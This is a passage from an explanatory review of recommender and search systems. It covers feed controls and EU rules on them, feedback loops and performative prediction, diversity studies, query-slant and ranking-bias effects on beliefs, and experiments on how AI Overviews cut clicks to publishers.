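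Two further sliders set the weights for engagement and for how "constructive" a post is, for example whether it contains reasoned argument or curiosity. The two weights start out equal. Suppose an insulting post scores 0.8 for engagement and 0.2 for constructiveness, and a thoughtful one scores 0.4 and 0.7. With both weights at 0.5, the thoughtful post ranks higher, by 0.55 to 0.50. If the user turns constructiveness down to zero, the insulting post ranks higher. A "Why Am I Seeing This?" panel shows how each part of the ranking affected a post's position.

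The system must follow the slider settings, but it still relies on people's behaviour, because the engagement score is a prediction based on what they did before. MySky also plans to accept written requests. Its makers acknowledge that their defaults express values, and those defaults matter a great deal if most of the 60,000 users never move a slider.

### How many people use the controls?

Probably few people use the effective feed controls regularly. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* reports that 44% of adult YouTube users in the United States didn't know these buttons existed, so at most 56% could have been using them, and people who know about a button don't necessarily press it regularly. Even Kuaishou's one-tap question got few answers.

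Bonsai's participants were unusually motivated. All but one were academics, all were active Bluesky users, and they received $50 for two interviews. Even so, only four put significant effort into improving their feeds. Five were satisfied with their first attempt and made minimal changes. The remaining six were disappointed and either stopped using their feed or built another. Participants who had used feed-building tools before were more willing to make the effort. People who are used to a feed that needs no setup will probably be less patient.

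Controls within the feed itself might help. Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025) built PILOT, which lets people customize a Bluesky feed while they browse. Their user study suggests that it increased people's sense of agency. But people can feel in control of a feed that hardly responds to them, so studies of how people feel also need to measure how much the feed responds.

Feed controls matter particularly to teenagers, since about one in five in the United States say they use some social media platforms almost constantly. Cameron Moy, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, reviewed the controls on the five platforms most popular with teenagers: YouTube, TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and Facebook. Annenberg School for Communication's *"Levers of Control" Teenagers Can Exercise Over Their Feeds on Social Media* (2026) reports that he found nine common types of control, that the selection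 varies widely between platforms, and that outsiders understand little about how the controls change feeds or how platforms label content. Labels matter because a teenager who asks for fewer dieting videos will still get any that the platform has labelled "fitness".

### What the law requires

Trattner summarizes two relevant duties in the Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems and how users can influence them. If a platform offers several ways of ordering content, it must let users choose and switch between them directly. Article 38 requires platforms and search engines that the EU designates as very large to offer, for each recommender system, at least one option that doesn't use profiling.

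Neither article requires a full reset. Article 38 also only requires platforms to offer an option without profiling, so a company can leave profiling on for everyone who doesn't turn it off.

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors are more ambitious. They recommend that users be able to reset their feeds completely and permanently, and that user feedback have swift, direct and lasting effects. A "Not interested" button whose effect wears off after a week would not meet that standard. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission uses them to assess whether platforms meet their legal duties to protect minors.

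An article in Tech Policy Press argues that laws centered on a feed that doesn't use personal data are too limited, and that platforms should have to offer finer control. Some American proposals go in this direction. Tech and Social Cohesion's *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?* describes a Minnesota law that would limit optimization that ignores users' stated preferences, and a model bill from the Knight-Georgetown Institute that would require platforms to take "all reasonable steps" to make their output consistent with those preferences. Platforms would then have to treat users' instructions as something closer to an obligation than to evidence, though the meaning of "reasonable" could be disputed for years.

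### Should an old instruction beat new behaviour?

One of critics' two main complaints about controls is that they shift work onto users. A company designs a feed that people regret using, and each person then has to find the menu, work out what the buttons do and keep pressing them. As Trattner points out, better controls can't replace safe defaults for people who never open the settings.

The other complaint is that later behaviour can override a deliberate choice. This seems especially unfair when someone uses a control because she doesn't trust her own behaviour. In the crisps model, she asks for the bowl to be taken away (system 2) but keeps eating (system 1). A feed that treats this kind of behaviour as a change of mind will bring back what she asked it to remove.

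Companies can reply that people change their minds and rarely update their settings. Instagram says it introduced Your Algorithm partly because people's interests change. If the runner excludes knee videos in March and injures her knee in October, she may have forgotten the exclusion and wonder why her feed is so unhelpful. A rigid topic filter can also hide things she would want to see, because topics overlap and software misclassifies posts.

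These are good reasons to give instructions an end date or to remind people about them, but much weaker reasons to let three watched videos cancel a request without telling the user. Trattner sensibly proposes that an explicit pause or removal should stay in force for its stated period unless the user changes it, while a softer "show less" can adapt to behaviour as long as the company says so. He would also let people suspend one inferred interest without losing the rest. With Dear Algo's three-day limit, users at least know when a request will end, although three days is very short for someone who wants to avoid a subject.

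Making controls binding wouldn't settle the complaint that they take work to use. Someone who never uses a control doesn't benefit when the system has to obey it, so the quality of the default feed would still matter more for most people.

### Testing whether a control keeps its promise

Most of this dispute is about what happens after the first few days, so a useful test has to run for weeks. Trattner suggests checking whether an excluded topic returns before the agreed date, and whether "show less" reduces a topic compared with a suitable baseline. Cloned accounts would make these checks fairly easy.

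Suppose researchers train an account until knee videos make up 20% of its feed, and then copy it many times. They randomly choose half of the copies and exclude knee videos for 30 days. In the second week, half of the accounts in each group watch three knee videos that the researchers open directly. The shares of knee videos in the fourth week might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Behaviour in week two | No control | Topic excluded, control binds | Topic excluded, control is only a signal |
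|---|---|---|---|
| No knee videos watched | 8% | 1% | 2% |
| Three knee videos watched | 15% | 1% | 11% |

The last two columns are alternative results for the same accounts. The two kinds of control look almost the same in the first row but differ in the second, because a binding exclusion should hold even when the account's behaviour points the other way. Without the first column, the researchers would credit the control with the whole fall from 20% to 1%, although 12 of those 19 points would have happened anyway.

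The researchers should have people label the videos instead of relying on the platform's own topics, since the videos the control misses will often be ones the platform has mislabelled. They should also check what else the control removes, because few runners would want one that hides half the running videos along with every knee video. Accounts that the user deliberately follows should still appear, and a search for knee pain should still work.

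Scripted accounts can't show how real people behave after using a control, so the test would also need volunteers. Some could use a button that secretly sends nothing, as in Mozilla's experiment, provided they had agreed beforehand that this might happen. The researchers could also ask each volunteer at the start how many knee videos she expects to see after excluding them, and compare her answer with the number that appear in her feed.

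## What happens when a system learns from choices it has shaped?

When the runner watches a knee video because it is at the top of her feed, the system treats the view as evidence that it should show her more knee videos. A system that learns this way can overestimate her interest, because its own ranking influenced what she watched. Some of these errors fade as more data arrive, but others become permanent. Which happens depends largely on whether every item keeps getting a chance to be seen and on how strongly people respond to what they are shown. Theory and simulations show that this feedback loop can do damage, but the field evidence is mixed.

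### Two equally good songs

Suppose a music app has two songs, A and B, which people like equally. Each starts with one click. The app plays each new listener one song, picking at random in proportion to past clicks, and the listener clicks on it.

The first listener is equally likely to get either song. If she gets A, it leads by 2 clicks to 1, so the next listener gets A with probability 2/3. The chance that the first two listeners both get A is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. If the app tossed a fair coin each time, the chance would be 1/4.

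After 98 listeners, the two songs have 100 clicks between them, and every split from 99–1 to 1–99 is equally likely. In about one run in five, one song has at least 90% of the clicks. The final split depends mostly on chance in the early clicks. The first click on A raises its expected final share from 50% to 67%, while a click after the 98th listener changes it by less than one percentage point.

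The app could still detect its mistake by comparing clicks per play instead of total clicks. A song that gets 80% of the plays also gets about 80% of the clicks, so its total makes it look more popular even though both songs get about the same number of clicks per play.

Now suppose the app always plays the song with more clicks. A coin toss gives the first listener A, which then leads 2–1, so every later listener gets A too. The app may collect a million clicks on A and still have only one on B. The data would look the same if B were a far better song, so no calculation can recover how people would respond to B.

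Using click rates wouldn't completely solve this problem. Suppose the app tries each song on ten people and from then on plays the one with the higher rate. If A's rate was high by luck, later plays will bring it down, but if B's was low by luck, B may get no more plays to correct it. The app therefore tends to correct its overestimates but not its underestimates.

### Training again and again

Most recommenders try to match items to individuals, so the damage is harder to see. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated communities of 100 users with fixed tastes. Ten new items arrived at each step, and each user chose one item. Users had a good idea of what they would enjoy, but they also favoured items near the top of the list, so much that they would choose the first item over the tenth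 unless the tenth appealed to them more than six times as much.

In one version, each recommender trained once, after 50 steps, and then ran for another 50. In the other, it first trained after ten steps and then retrained at every step on all the choices so far, including those its own lists had influenced.

To measure how alike people's choices became, the researchers paired each user with the one the system rated most similar. They divided the number of items both had chosen by the number that at least one of them had chosen. If two people each chose ten songs and had five in common, their overlap would be 5/15, or 0.33. People with similar tastes should overlap somewhat, so they subtracted the overlap that the same users would have under an ideal recommender based on everyone's true tastes.

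When the recommenders were trained only once, overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. With repeated training, it rose above the ideal level for every recommender except the one that made random suggestions, and users didn't get more enjoyment. This decline in the differences between what people consume is called homogenisation. Homogenisation also seems to have hurt some users more than others, because those who lost the most enjoyment generally had the most overlap with their nearest neighbour.

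The loop can also mislead companies and researchers who test new systems on old records. If an earlier recommender influenced the choices in those records, the test favours new recommenders that resemble the earlier one. Chaney and colleagues give the example of MovieLens, a film website whose public data researchers often use for such tests. The site recommends films by finding patterns across users' ratings, so methods that do the same will probably score well on its data.

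### When attention feeds interest

In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) drop the assumption that tastes are fixed. In their main example, a user's interest in an item rises when she clicks on it and falls when she skips it. They call the loop degenerate if her interest can move arbitrarily far from where it started.

Suppose each click raises a user's interest in an item by 0.01 and each pass lowers it by 0.01. In the simulation, a user with an interest of 0 clicks half the time, and a user with an interest of 1 clicks 73% of the time. The second user's interest therefore rises by an average of (0.73 − 0.27) × 0.01 = 0.0046 each time she sees the item, and she clicks more often as it rises. A user who starts at −1 drifts downwards at the same speed.

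Jiang and colleagues prove that a user's interest in an item goes to one extreme or the other if the system keeps showing the item forever, each change in interest has a maximum size, and the average drift away from the middle does not shrink to zero. Under these conditions, the recommender can affect only how fast this happens.

In this model, more accurate recommendations push a user's interests to extremes faster. With 100 items and lists of five, this happened sooner with a recommender given the user's exact interests than with algorithms that had to learn them. With both types, the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to about five items. Random lists also led to extremes, but much more slowly.

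The crucial assumption is that seeing an item increases a person's interest in it. In a simpler version of the model, the gap between someone's interest and its resting level is multiplied by 1 + k each time they see the item. If k = 0.1, the gap grows almost sevenfold over 20 viewings. If k = −0.1, perhaps because people tire of things they see often, the gap shrinks to about an eighth and the loop isn't degenerate. The proofs don't establish whether k is positive or negative for real people.

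### A stable model may not be the best one

A more general theory covers any prediction that affects what it predicts, such as a credit score or a traffic forecast. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues introduced it in 2020 in *Performative Prediction*. They distinguish between two kinds of model:

- A stable model has the smallest error of any model on the data that its own use produces. If the company retrains it on those data, it gets the same model back.
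- An optimal model has the smallest error when every model faces the data that its own use would produce.

Their coin-flipping example also works with songs. Suppose an app has two kinds of songs, and listeners would finish 60% of the first kind and 40% of the second if the app treated them alike. The app gives better places to songs it expects people to finish, which makes people finish them more often. If it predicts that listeners will finish (50 + θ)% of the first kind and (50 − θ)% of the second, they actually finish (60 + 0.3θ)% and (40 − 0.3θ)%.

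The app starts with θ = 0 and observes a difference of 10 points from 50%. It retrains and predicts 10, but the better placement raises the difference to 13. The difference rises to 13.9 after the next retraining, then to 14.2, and settles at 10/(1 − 0.3) = 14.3. The app now predicts that people will finish 64.3% of the first kind of song, and they do. There is no sign of a problem in its data, although the app has caused 30% of the difference.

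The optimal model is even more extreme, setting θ at 10/(1 − 0.6) = 25 and so predicting that people will finish 75% of these songs. They actually finish 67.5%, so the prediction is 7.5 points too high. But if a finished song counts as 1 and an unfinished one as 0, the average squared error is 0.225, compared with 0.230 for the stable model. The error is lower because the exaggerated predictions make people's behaviour more one-sided and therefore easier to predict.

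A model that is optimal in this sense does not necessarily leave listeners better off. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey, also called *Performative Prediction*, points out that a platform can predict well either by learning what people do now or by pushing them towards behaviour that fits its predictions. The survey compares stable models to echo chambers, because the data they produce give no reason to change them. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate predictions are always possible, however strongly they influence events, but shows that they are often undesirable.

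### When does retraining settle?

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if:

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how much the data change when the model changes. Training tries to reduce an error, and γ measures how sharply that error curves around its lowest point, while β measures how strongly its slope responds to changes in the data. Roughly, retraining settles if people don't react too strongly to changes in the model.

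Each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is 0.5, ten rounds remove over 99.9% of the distance. A small ε also keeps the stable model close to the optimal one, if the error doesn't change too abruptly with the data. With a larger ε, retraining can settle on a bad model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods for finding stable models produce a model with the largest possible error.

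Retraining may also never settle. Suppose a traffic app predicts the chance of a jam on a bridge, and drivers avoid the bridge whenever the prediction is at least 50%. If the app predicts 100%, the bridge stays clear, so the app learns to predict 0%. Then everyone takes the bridge and there is a jam, so the app goes back to predicting 100%.

Sharp cut-offs like this are common. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of doctors who treat every patient above a certain predicted risk. The paper proposes choosing at random between several models. If the traffic app predicts 50% on a random half of days and 49.9% on the rest, there will be a jam on about half the days, and no single prediction would have fitted those days noticeably better.

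*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) had already shown that a company can achieve this kind of stability by retraining repeatedly and choosing at random among the resulting models. Farina and Perdomo's method needs far fewer models, but how many it needs still grows with the number of parameters. They suggest that a large platform might release only a few dozen models a year, so the guarantee has little direct use for a neural network with billions of parameters.

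Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic about ordinary retraining. In his example, a video's watch time depends partly on its quality and partly on the platform's prediction, because the platform gives better places to videos with high predictions. In a simplified form:

Average watch time = quality + β × predicted watch time

This β is the strength of the platform's influence, not the β in the earlier condition. If it is greater than 1, the predictions will usually grow without limit. But engineers can add a penalty δ for large predictions, so that each retraining gives:

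New prediction = (quality + β × old prediction) / (1 + δ)

The predictions then settle in proportion to quality whenever δ > β − 1. Suppose β = 3 and δ = 6, and the platform starts out badly wrong about two videos:

| Rounds of retraining | Prediction for video A (quality 2) | Prediction for video B (quality 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 4.43 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
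| Eventually | 0.50 | 0.25 |

By the fifth round, the predictions rank the better video first, but they are much too low, since people will actually watch A for 3.5.

This result holds only if every video keeps appearing for somebody, which isn't true of the app that always plays the leader. It also requires β to be the same for every video. Some videos may benefit more than others from a good position, for example because they have eye-catching thumbnails. With δ = 6, a video with quality 2 and β = 1 settles at 2/(7 − 1) = 0.33, while one with quality 1 and β = 5 settles at 1/(7 − 5) = 0.5, so the worse video stays on top.

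### More varied and more alike

*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) used real Amazon purchases by 2,191 people to simulate two years of shopping. The recommenders were retrained regularly on the simulated purchases. For each purchase, a shopper either picked from a list of 20 recommendations or chose for herself, and the researchers varied how often she used the list.

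When people used recommendation lists more, each person spread their purchases more evenly across the products they bought, reducing the unevenness by 11% to 35%, depending on the recommender. But with most recommenders, total sales became more concentrated on popular products.

A recommender can make each person's purchases more varied while making the group's purchases less varied. Suppose ten people each buy a different product, and a recommender then leads them all to buy the same three bestsellers instead. Each person now buys three products rather than one, but the group as a whole buys only three rather than ten.

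Whether shoppers' purchases became more alike depended on the algorithm. With LightGCN, the average overlap between shoppers' purchases rose by up to 110%, because it recommended only the 20 most popular products. With NeuMF, the most accurate recommender in the study, overlap fell by up to 33%, so following recommendations doesn't always make people buy more of the same things.

Individual variety probably rises largely because of how the simulated people shop without recommendations. They choose from a set in which 40% of the products are popular with everyone, 40% are their own past favourites and only 20% are new to them. Almost anyone who picks from a list of 20 recommended products will buy more varied things than someone with such strong habits. If real shoppers explore more on their own than the simulated ones do, the same lists would broaden their purchases less, and might even narrow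 them.

*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) added data from the music service Last.fm and tracked changes in diversity month by month. Heavier use of recommendations again often went with greater individual diversity at the end, especially for music. But diversity fell over time at every level of use, and the researchers concluded that the apparent increase was illusory.

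That conclusion seems too strong to me, because diversity also fell when the simulated people ignored the recommendations completely. Their habit of returning to old favourites could explain much of the decline.

Both studies also measure individual diversity in a slightly odd way. They use a Gini coefficient, which shows how evenly someone spreads her choices over the items she has already chosen. A listener who plays two artists ten times each scores 0, meaning perfectly even. If she then plays a third artist once, her score rises to 0.29, so trying a new artist counts as becoming less diverse.

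### Shops, podcasts and the Music Lab

Field experiments don't have to assume how people behave, but their results also differ. *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2019) reports a randomized experiment on a large retailer's website. Recommendations based on other customers' behaviour made total sales less diverse, even though individuals could end up buying a wider range of products. Niche products sold more than they would have without recommendations, but popular products gained even more, so niche products lost market share.

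*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment on Spotify that compared personalized podcast recommendations with a selection of popular podcasts. Personalization increased podcast listening by about 29%. It made each person's listening about 12% less diverse, but made listening across all users about 6% more diverse.

The comparison groups could explain much of this difference. The retailer's control group saw no recommendations, whereas Spotify's saw popular podcasts, which would push people towards the same few shows. Almost any personalized list would spread listeners across more shows. People also use shops and podcasts differently, so we can't assume either result holds for recommender systems in general.

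*Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) found that listeners whose music became more diverse had shifted away from algorithmic recommendations. This fits the podcast result, but these listeners chose how to listen, so a growing curiosity about music could have caused both changes.

These studies mostly show how recommendations affect people, not what years of retraining do. If a company randomly assigns users to two groups but trains one model on everyone's data, both groups are part of the same feedback loop.

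The Music Lab experiment avoided this problem by running several loops separately, though it had no personalized recommendations. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) describe it in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. On their website, 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download the ones they liked. The researchers randomly assigned visitors either to see only the names of the songs and bands or to join one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world started with no downloads.

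The songs' success was more unequal in the worlds where people saw download counts, and it varied from one world to another. The song "Lockdown" by 52metro ranked 26th among people who saw no counts, but first in one world and 40th in another. Success became even more unequal and unpredictable when the researchers listed the songs in order of downloads.

Quality still mattered, at least as measured by downloads among people who saw no counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, so chance mattered less than in the example with two equally good songs. It still had plenty of influence on how the songs in between did.

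### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is random exploration, which means sometimes showing people items the system wouldn't otherwise choose. Suppose the music app plays the leader, A, to 900 listeners and B to a random 100. If 50% of people like A and 60% like B, 100 listeners are roughly enough to notice that B is better. If only 30% like B, about 20 more people hear something they don't like than if the app had played A to everyone.

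Testing two songs this way takes few showings, but a large platform has far more items to test. Giving a million new videos 100 showings each would take 100 million showings, and many of those would go to bad videos. More efficient methods focus on the items whose quality is most uncertain. One algorithm that Jiang and colleagues tested starts with items it has never shown, and then gives a bonus to those it has rarely shown.

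Exploration can also backfire. In a simulation by Jiang and colleagues, adding a little randomness to a recommender that knew the user's interests made those interests more extreme, because the recommender found the items that reinforced them fastest. More randomness slowed this process. Jiang and colleagues recommend that systems explore continuously and steadily add new items, so they don't have to keep showing the same ones. Adding new items would be difficult for a service with a fixed catalogue.

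Reweighting doesn't require showing anyone a worse list. It works like the correction for position, but uses the chance that the system showed the item instead of the chance that the person looked at it. In a preliminary test by Chaney and colleagues, reweighting both reduced homogenisation and increased users' enjoyment.

Reweighting requires the company to record which items it showed and how likely it was to show each one. Like the position correction, it is unreliable for items that people rarely see and useless for those they never see, so it needs some exploration to work.

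*The Dynamics of Recommender Systems* (Krauth, 2022) uses simulations to compare another correction for the feedback loop with a recommender that learns from responses to its own recommendations and one that learns from responses to randomly chosen items. The random data are a useful benchmark, but collecting them on a real service would mean giving many people random recommendations.

Companies can also withhold personalized recommendations from a small random group of users for several months. Comparing this group with other users shows how the recommender affects people's choices, and the group's behaviour provides training data that the recommender has influenced less. But people in the group may get a worse service and use it less.

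Even held-out users don't fully escape the recommender's influence. Friends or the charts may introduce them to songs it made popular, and musicians may already be writing songs to suit it. To measure the feedback loop, a company could divide its users into separate worlds, like those in the Music Lab, and train a different model on each. But each model would have less data, and people would still talk to friends in other worlds.

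## How do search users shape the answers they receive?

People who expect a certain answer sometimes word their queries in a way that makes the search engine more likely to return it, so they influence their results before any ranking happens. When the search engine writes the answer itself, people visit fewer websites, including those that supply its information. Good experimental evidence supports both effects, but it is much less clear how much they change people's beliefs in everyday life, or what publishers will still produce in ten years.

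### Searching for benefits or for risks

Suppose a runner suspects that running is wearing out her knees and searches for "running knee damage", while a friend who thinks running is healthy searches for "running good for knees". Each gets pages that match her words and may become more confident in what she already thought. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, tested this idea in 21 studies with 9,906 people.

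Researchers asked 768 people what they believed about six topics, such as the health effects of caffeine, and what they would type into Google to learn more. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis rated which way each query leaned. Most queries didn't lean either way, and the share that did ranged from 9% for crime rates to 34% for the economic effects of coronavirus. But queries tended to lean towards what the person already believed, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.24. When 713 other people each chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, the correlation was 0.34. Only 8% of them said they had worded the query to confirm their belief, so most of this leaning seems to be unintentional.

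Leung and Urminsky tested whether the wording of a search affects beliefs by assigning it at random. In six studies with 1,658 people, some searched Google for one side of a question, such as "Nuclear energy is good", and others for the opposite side. Afterwards, the two groups' beliefs differed by 0.29 standard deviations for crime rates, 1.08 for caffeine and 1.39 for nuclear energy. When 251 people saw identical results under different caffeine queries, their beliefs were about the same, so the search terms alone didn't cause the difference.

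Chatbot answers had a similar effect. The researchers showed 774 people answers from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) to opposite queries. Beliefs about gas prices, crime rates and nuclear energy differed by 0.50 to 0.53 standard deviations, even though the answers also acknowledged the other side. GPT-3.5 is now out of date, and newer assistants may handle one-sided questions differently.

A search can also affect what people do. After searching for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, 346 students in the Netherlands chose an energy drink to take home. Of those who had read about benefits, 52% chose the caffeinated version, compared with 36% of those who had read about risks.

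The effect is probably much smaller when people choose their own words, since most of their queries barely favor one side. In another study, 751 people rated their beliefs about caffeine and then searched, some with their own query and others with "caffeine health benefits and risks". A one-point difference in belief before the search predicted a 0.64-point difference afterwards among people who used their own words, and a 0.55-point difference among those who used the balanced query. The slant of people's own queries explained only about 0.045 of the 0.64 points, or 7%. People mostly kept their beliefs for other reasons, perhaps because a few minutes of reading counted for little against years of experience with coffee.

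### Broader queries and broader results

Searching again doesn't seem to change people's earlier beliefs much. In a small study of 130 people, those who did a second search held on to those beliefs at least as strongly as those who did only one.

Prompting people to think about their wording worked better, but only partly. Leung and Urminsky assigned 431 people to search for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, and asked half of them to consider beforehand how the opposite search might have changed their beliefs. The benefits and risks groups differed by 0.87 points on a seven-point scale with this prompt and by 1.67 points without it.

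It may be easier to change the results. A search engine built for one study secretly alternated between results for a person's own query and results for "caffeine health risks and benefits". In a test with 193 people, those who saw the mixture rated caffeine's health effects at 4.72 on average, compared with 4.22 for those who saw ordinary results. In a study with 793 people, a chatbot instructed to cover several perspectives also changed beliefs about age and mental ability, from 3.40 to 3.98. In both cases, people found the broader information about as useful and relevant as the narrower information.

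This suggests that search companies could broaden their results without annoying users, at least on topics like these. But these studies didn't test whether people's beliefs became more accurate. A balanced list makes sense for caffeine, which has both benefits and risks, but someone who searches for "moon landing fake" would learn little from a list split evenly between the two sides. Companies would have to decide which questions deserve broader results, and people would disagree with some of their decisions.

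### When the ranking is biased

In the search engine manipulation effect, bias comes from the order of the results rather than from people's queries, which can be neutral. *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact on the outcomes of elections* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) reports five randomized experiments on the effect, with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants researched candidates on a mock search engine that ranked pages in favour of one candidate, the other or neither.

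Epstein and Robertson concluded that biased rankings could shift undecided voters' preferences by 20% or more. In a large online experiment with Americans, the shift was 37.1%, measured as the relative increase in the number of people who would vote for the candidate their ranking favoured. If 50 out of 100 people supported that candidate before searching, about 69 would afterwards.

Search engines have less influence in real elections than they had over the Americans in this experiment. Most of the Americans knew very little about the candidates, who were running in an Australian election, and had no campaign, friends or news coverage to weigh against the search results. The effect was smaller among Indian voters during their own country's election. The researchers also measured preferences straight after the search, when the pages were fresh in people's minds. The experiments show what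 a biased ranking could do, but not whether any search company has one.

Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* and found that biased rankings shifted voting preferences by 39.0%. A warning about the bias reduced the shift to 22.1%, and a more detailed warning reduced it to 13.8%. Only alternating between pages that favoured each candidate eliminated it, so, as with narrow queries, changing the results worked better than warning the user.

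In *This Is Not What We Ordered*, Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) gave people with mild opinions on five debated topics a balanced set of search results and varied how strongly the ranking favoured one side. Opinions changed by similar amounts whatever the ranking. Their exploratory analysis suggests that people move towards the majority view among the pages they read. If that's right, a biased ranking matters mainly when it keeps people from reading the other side, and a one-sided query can do the same by leaving the other side's pages out of the results.

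### Clicks before and after the AI Overview

Google's AI Overviews, summaries introduced in 2024, can make it unnecessary to open any of the search results. Website owners have complained about losing visits since then, and browsing records support their complaint. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed 68,879 Google searches by 900 American adults in March 2025, and 18% of the searches produced a summary. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source inside the summary in only 1% of visits to pages that had one. They also ended their browsing session more often after visiting a page with a summary (26% against 16%).

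Google responded that Pew's study used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to Search Engine Journal's *Validity Of Pew Research On Google AI Search Results Challenged*. The article adds that the sample is a tiny share of the roughly 500 billion searches people make each month. This is a poor objection, because a sample's precision depends on its size and how researchers chose it, and hardly at all on the size of the population. The small number of participants, 900, limits the study more than the number of searches, 68,879.

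Search Engine Journal also points out that Pew repeated the March searches in April to see which ones produced summaries. Some pages probably had a summary in one month but not the other, so Pew would have put them in the wrong group. If those errors were random, they would have made the two groups look more alike, so the true gap would be larger than the reported one.

The most important problem is that summaries appear more often for some kinds of searches than others. In Pew's data, 60% of queries that began with a question word produced one, compared with 8% of queries with one or two words. Someone who types "when is the next full moon" may never have wanted to visit a website. In a later paper by Pew researchers, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) found that the difference in clicks between searches with and without summaries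 remained after accounting for query length and form and for differences between people. But they say their data can't show that the summaries caused it.

### Hiding the AI Overview

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran a randomized experiment. Early in 2026, 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on a desktop computer installed a browser extension for two weeks. For 374 of them, chosen at random, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google's ordinary page, and the remaining 295 had all their searches redirected to AI Mode. More than 95% of those with ordinary pages or hidden Overviews either noticed no change or weren't sure whether they had.

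PPC Land reports the figures from the June revision of the paper. Google produced an Overview for about 41% of searches. On those searches, people averaged 0.37 organic clicks (clicks on unpaid links to other websites) per search when they could see the Overview and 0.62 when the extension hid it. Overviews reduced these clicks by 39.8%. The share of searches that ended without a visit to another website was 73% with the Overview and 54% without it. Clicks on advertisements didn't change significantly. On searches that didn't trigger an Overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, as expected if the extension only hid Overviews.

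The loss of organic clicks across all searches is smaller, because most searches had no Overview. In the April draft, people made 0.64 organic clicks per search with Overviews hidden and 0.52 with Google's ordinary pages, nearly a fifth fewer.

Almost all of the effect came from Overviews at the very top of the page, where Google placed more than 87% of them. Hiding these roughly doubled clicks on the first organic result, from 0.12 to 0.23 per search in the draft. Hiding lower Overviews made no difference. This fits the examination model, in which people mostly click on what they are likely to look at. But Google decides where each Overview goes, so the lower ones may appear in searches where people want a website anyway.

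Overviews could still benefit publishers if they led people to search more. People with ordinary pages made an average of 98 searches in two weeks, and those with hidden Overviews made five fewer. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the margin of error runs from about 22 fewer searches to 12 more, so the experiment can't rule out that Overviews moderately increased searching. Any increase didn't make up for the lost clicks, though. On the affected searches, people with ordinary pages made 16 organic clicks over the two weeks, and those with hidden Overviews made about 7.6 more.

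Google has also argued that the clicks that remain when Overviews appear are more valuable. If Overviews mainly prevented pointless visits, hiding them should bring those visits back and lower the average quality of visits. PPC Land reports no meaningful difference in how long people stayed, how often they pressed the back button or how often they left within ten seconds. These are rough measures, but they don't support Google's argument.

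Overviews also didn't make people noticeably happier with Google. The two groups gave almost identical ratings for satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it. Agarwal and Sen reasonably conclude that Overviews brought no measurable improvement. Overviews could still have saved people a few seconds on each search without affecting a general rating of Google after two weeks, but a large benefit would be more likely to show up.

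### What happened in AI Mode

AI Mode seems to reduce clicks further. People who kept using it made 0.36 organic clicks per search, compared with 0.53 for people who saw Google's ordinary pages. The real gap may be larger, because Agarwal and Sen counted a whole conversation, including follow-up questions, as one search.

People also disliked AI Mode. Ordinary search scored about 4 on the five-point scale, and AI Mode scored 1.14 points lower for satisfaction and 0.87 points lower for ease of finding information. Many participants uninstalled the extension or used another extension to get around the redirection. The average ratings would probably have been even lower if everyone had stayed, since the people who hated AI Mode most were presumably the most likely to leave.

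For this reason, Agarwal and Sen treat the comparison as exploratory. It also provides little evidence about people who choose AI Mode, because the extension sent every search there, even when someone only wanted to find a website they already knew. Someone who opens AI Mode to plan a training schedule may be happy with it.

### Satisfied, or just not checking?

When a person doesn't click on a search result, she may have found what she needed, or she may have accepted an answer she should have checked. According to heise online's *Google's AI search*, Google accepts that simple factual queries may end without a click. But if a runner reads that her knee pain will go away in a week and closes the page, the record looks the same whether the summary was right or wrong.

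People in the experiment who saw no summary had to open a page to get an answer, so their extra clicks weren't necessarily attempts to check anything. Opening a page also gave them a chance to notice who wrote it, when, and what else it said. Someone who reads a summary has to make a separate effort to find this out.

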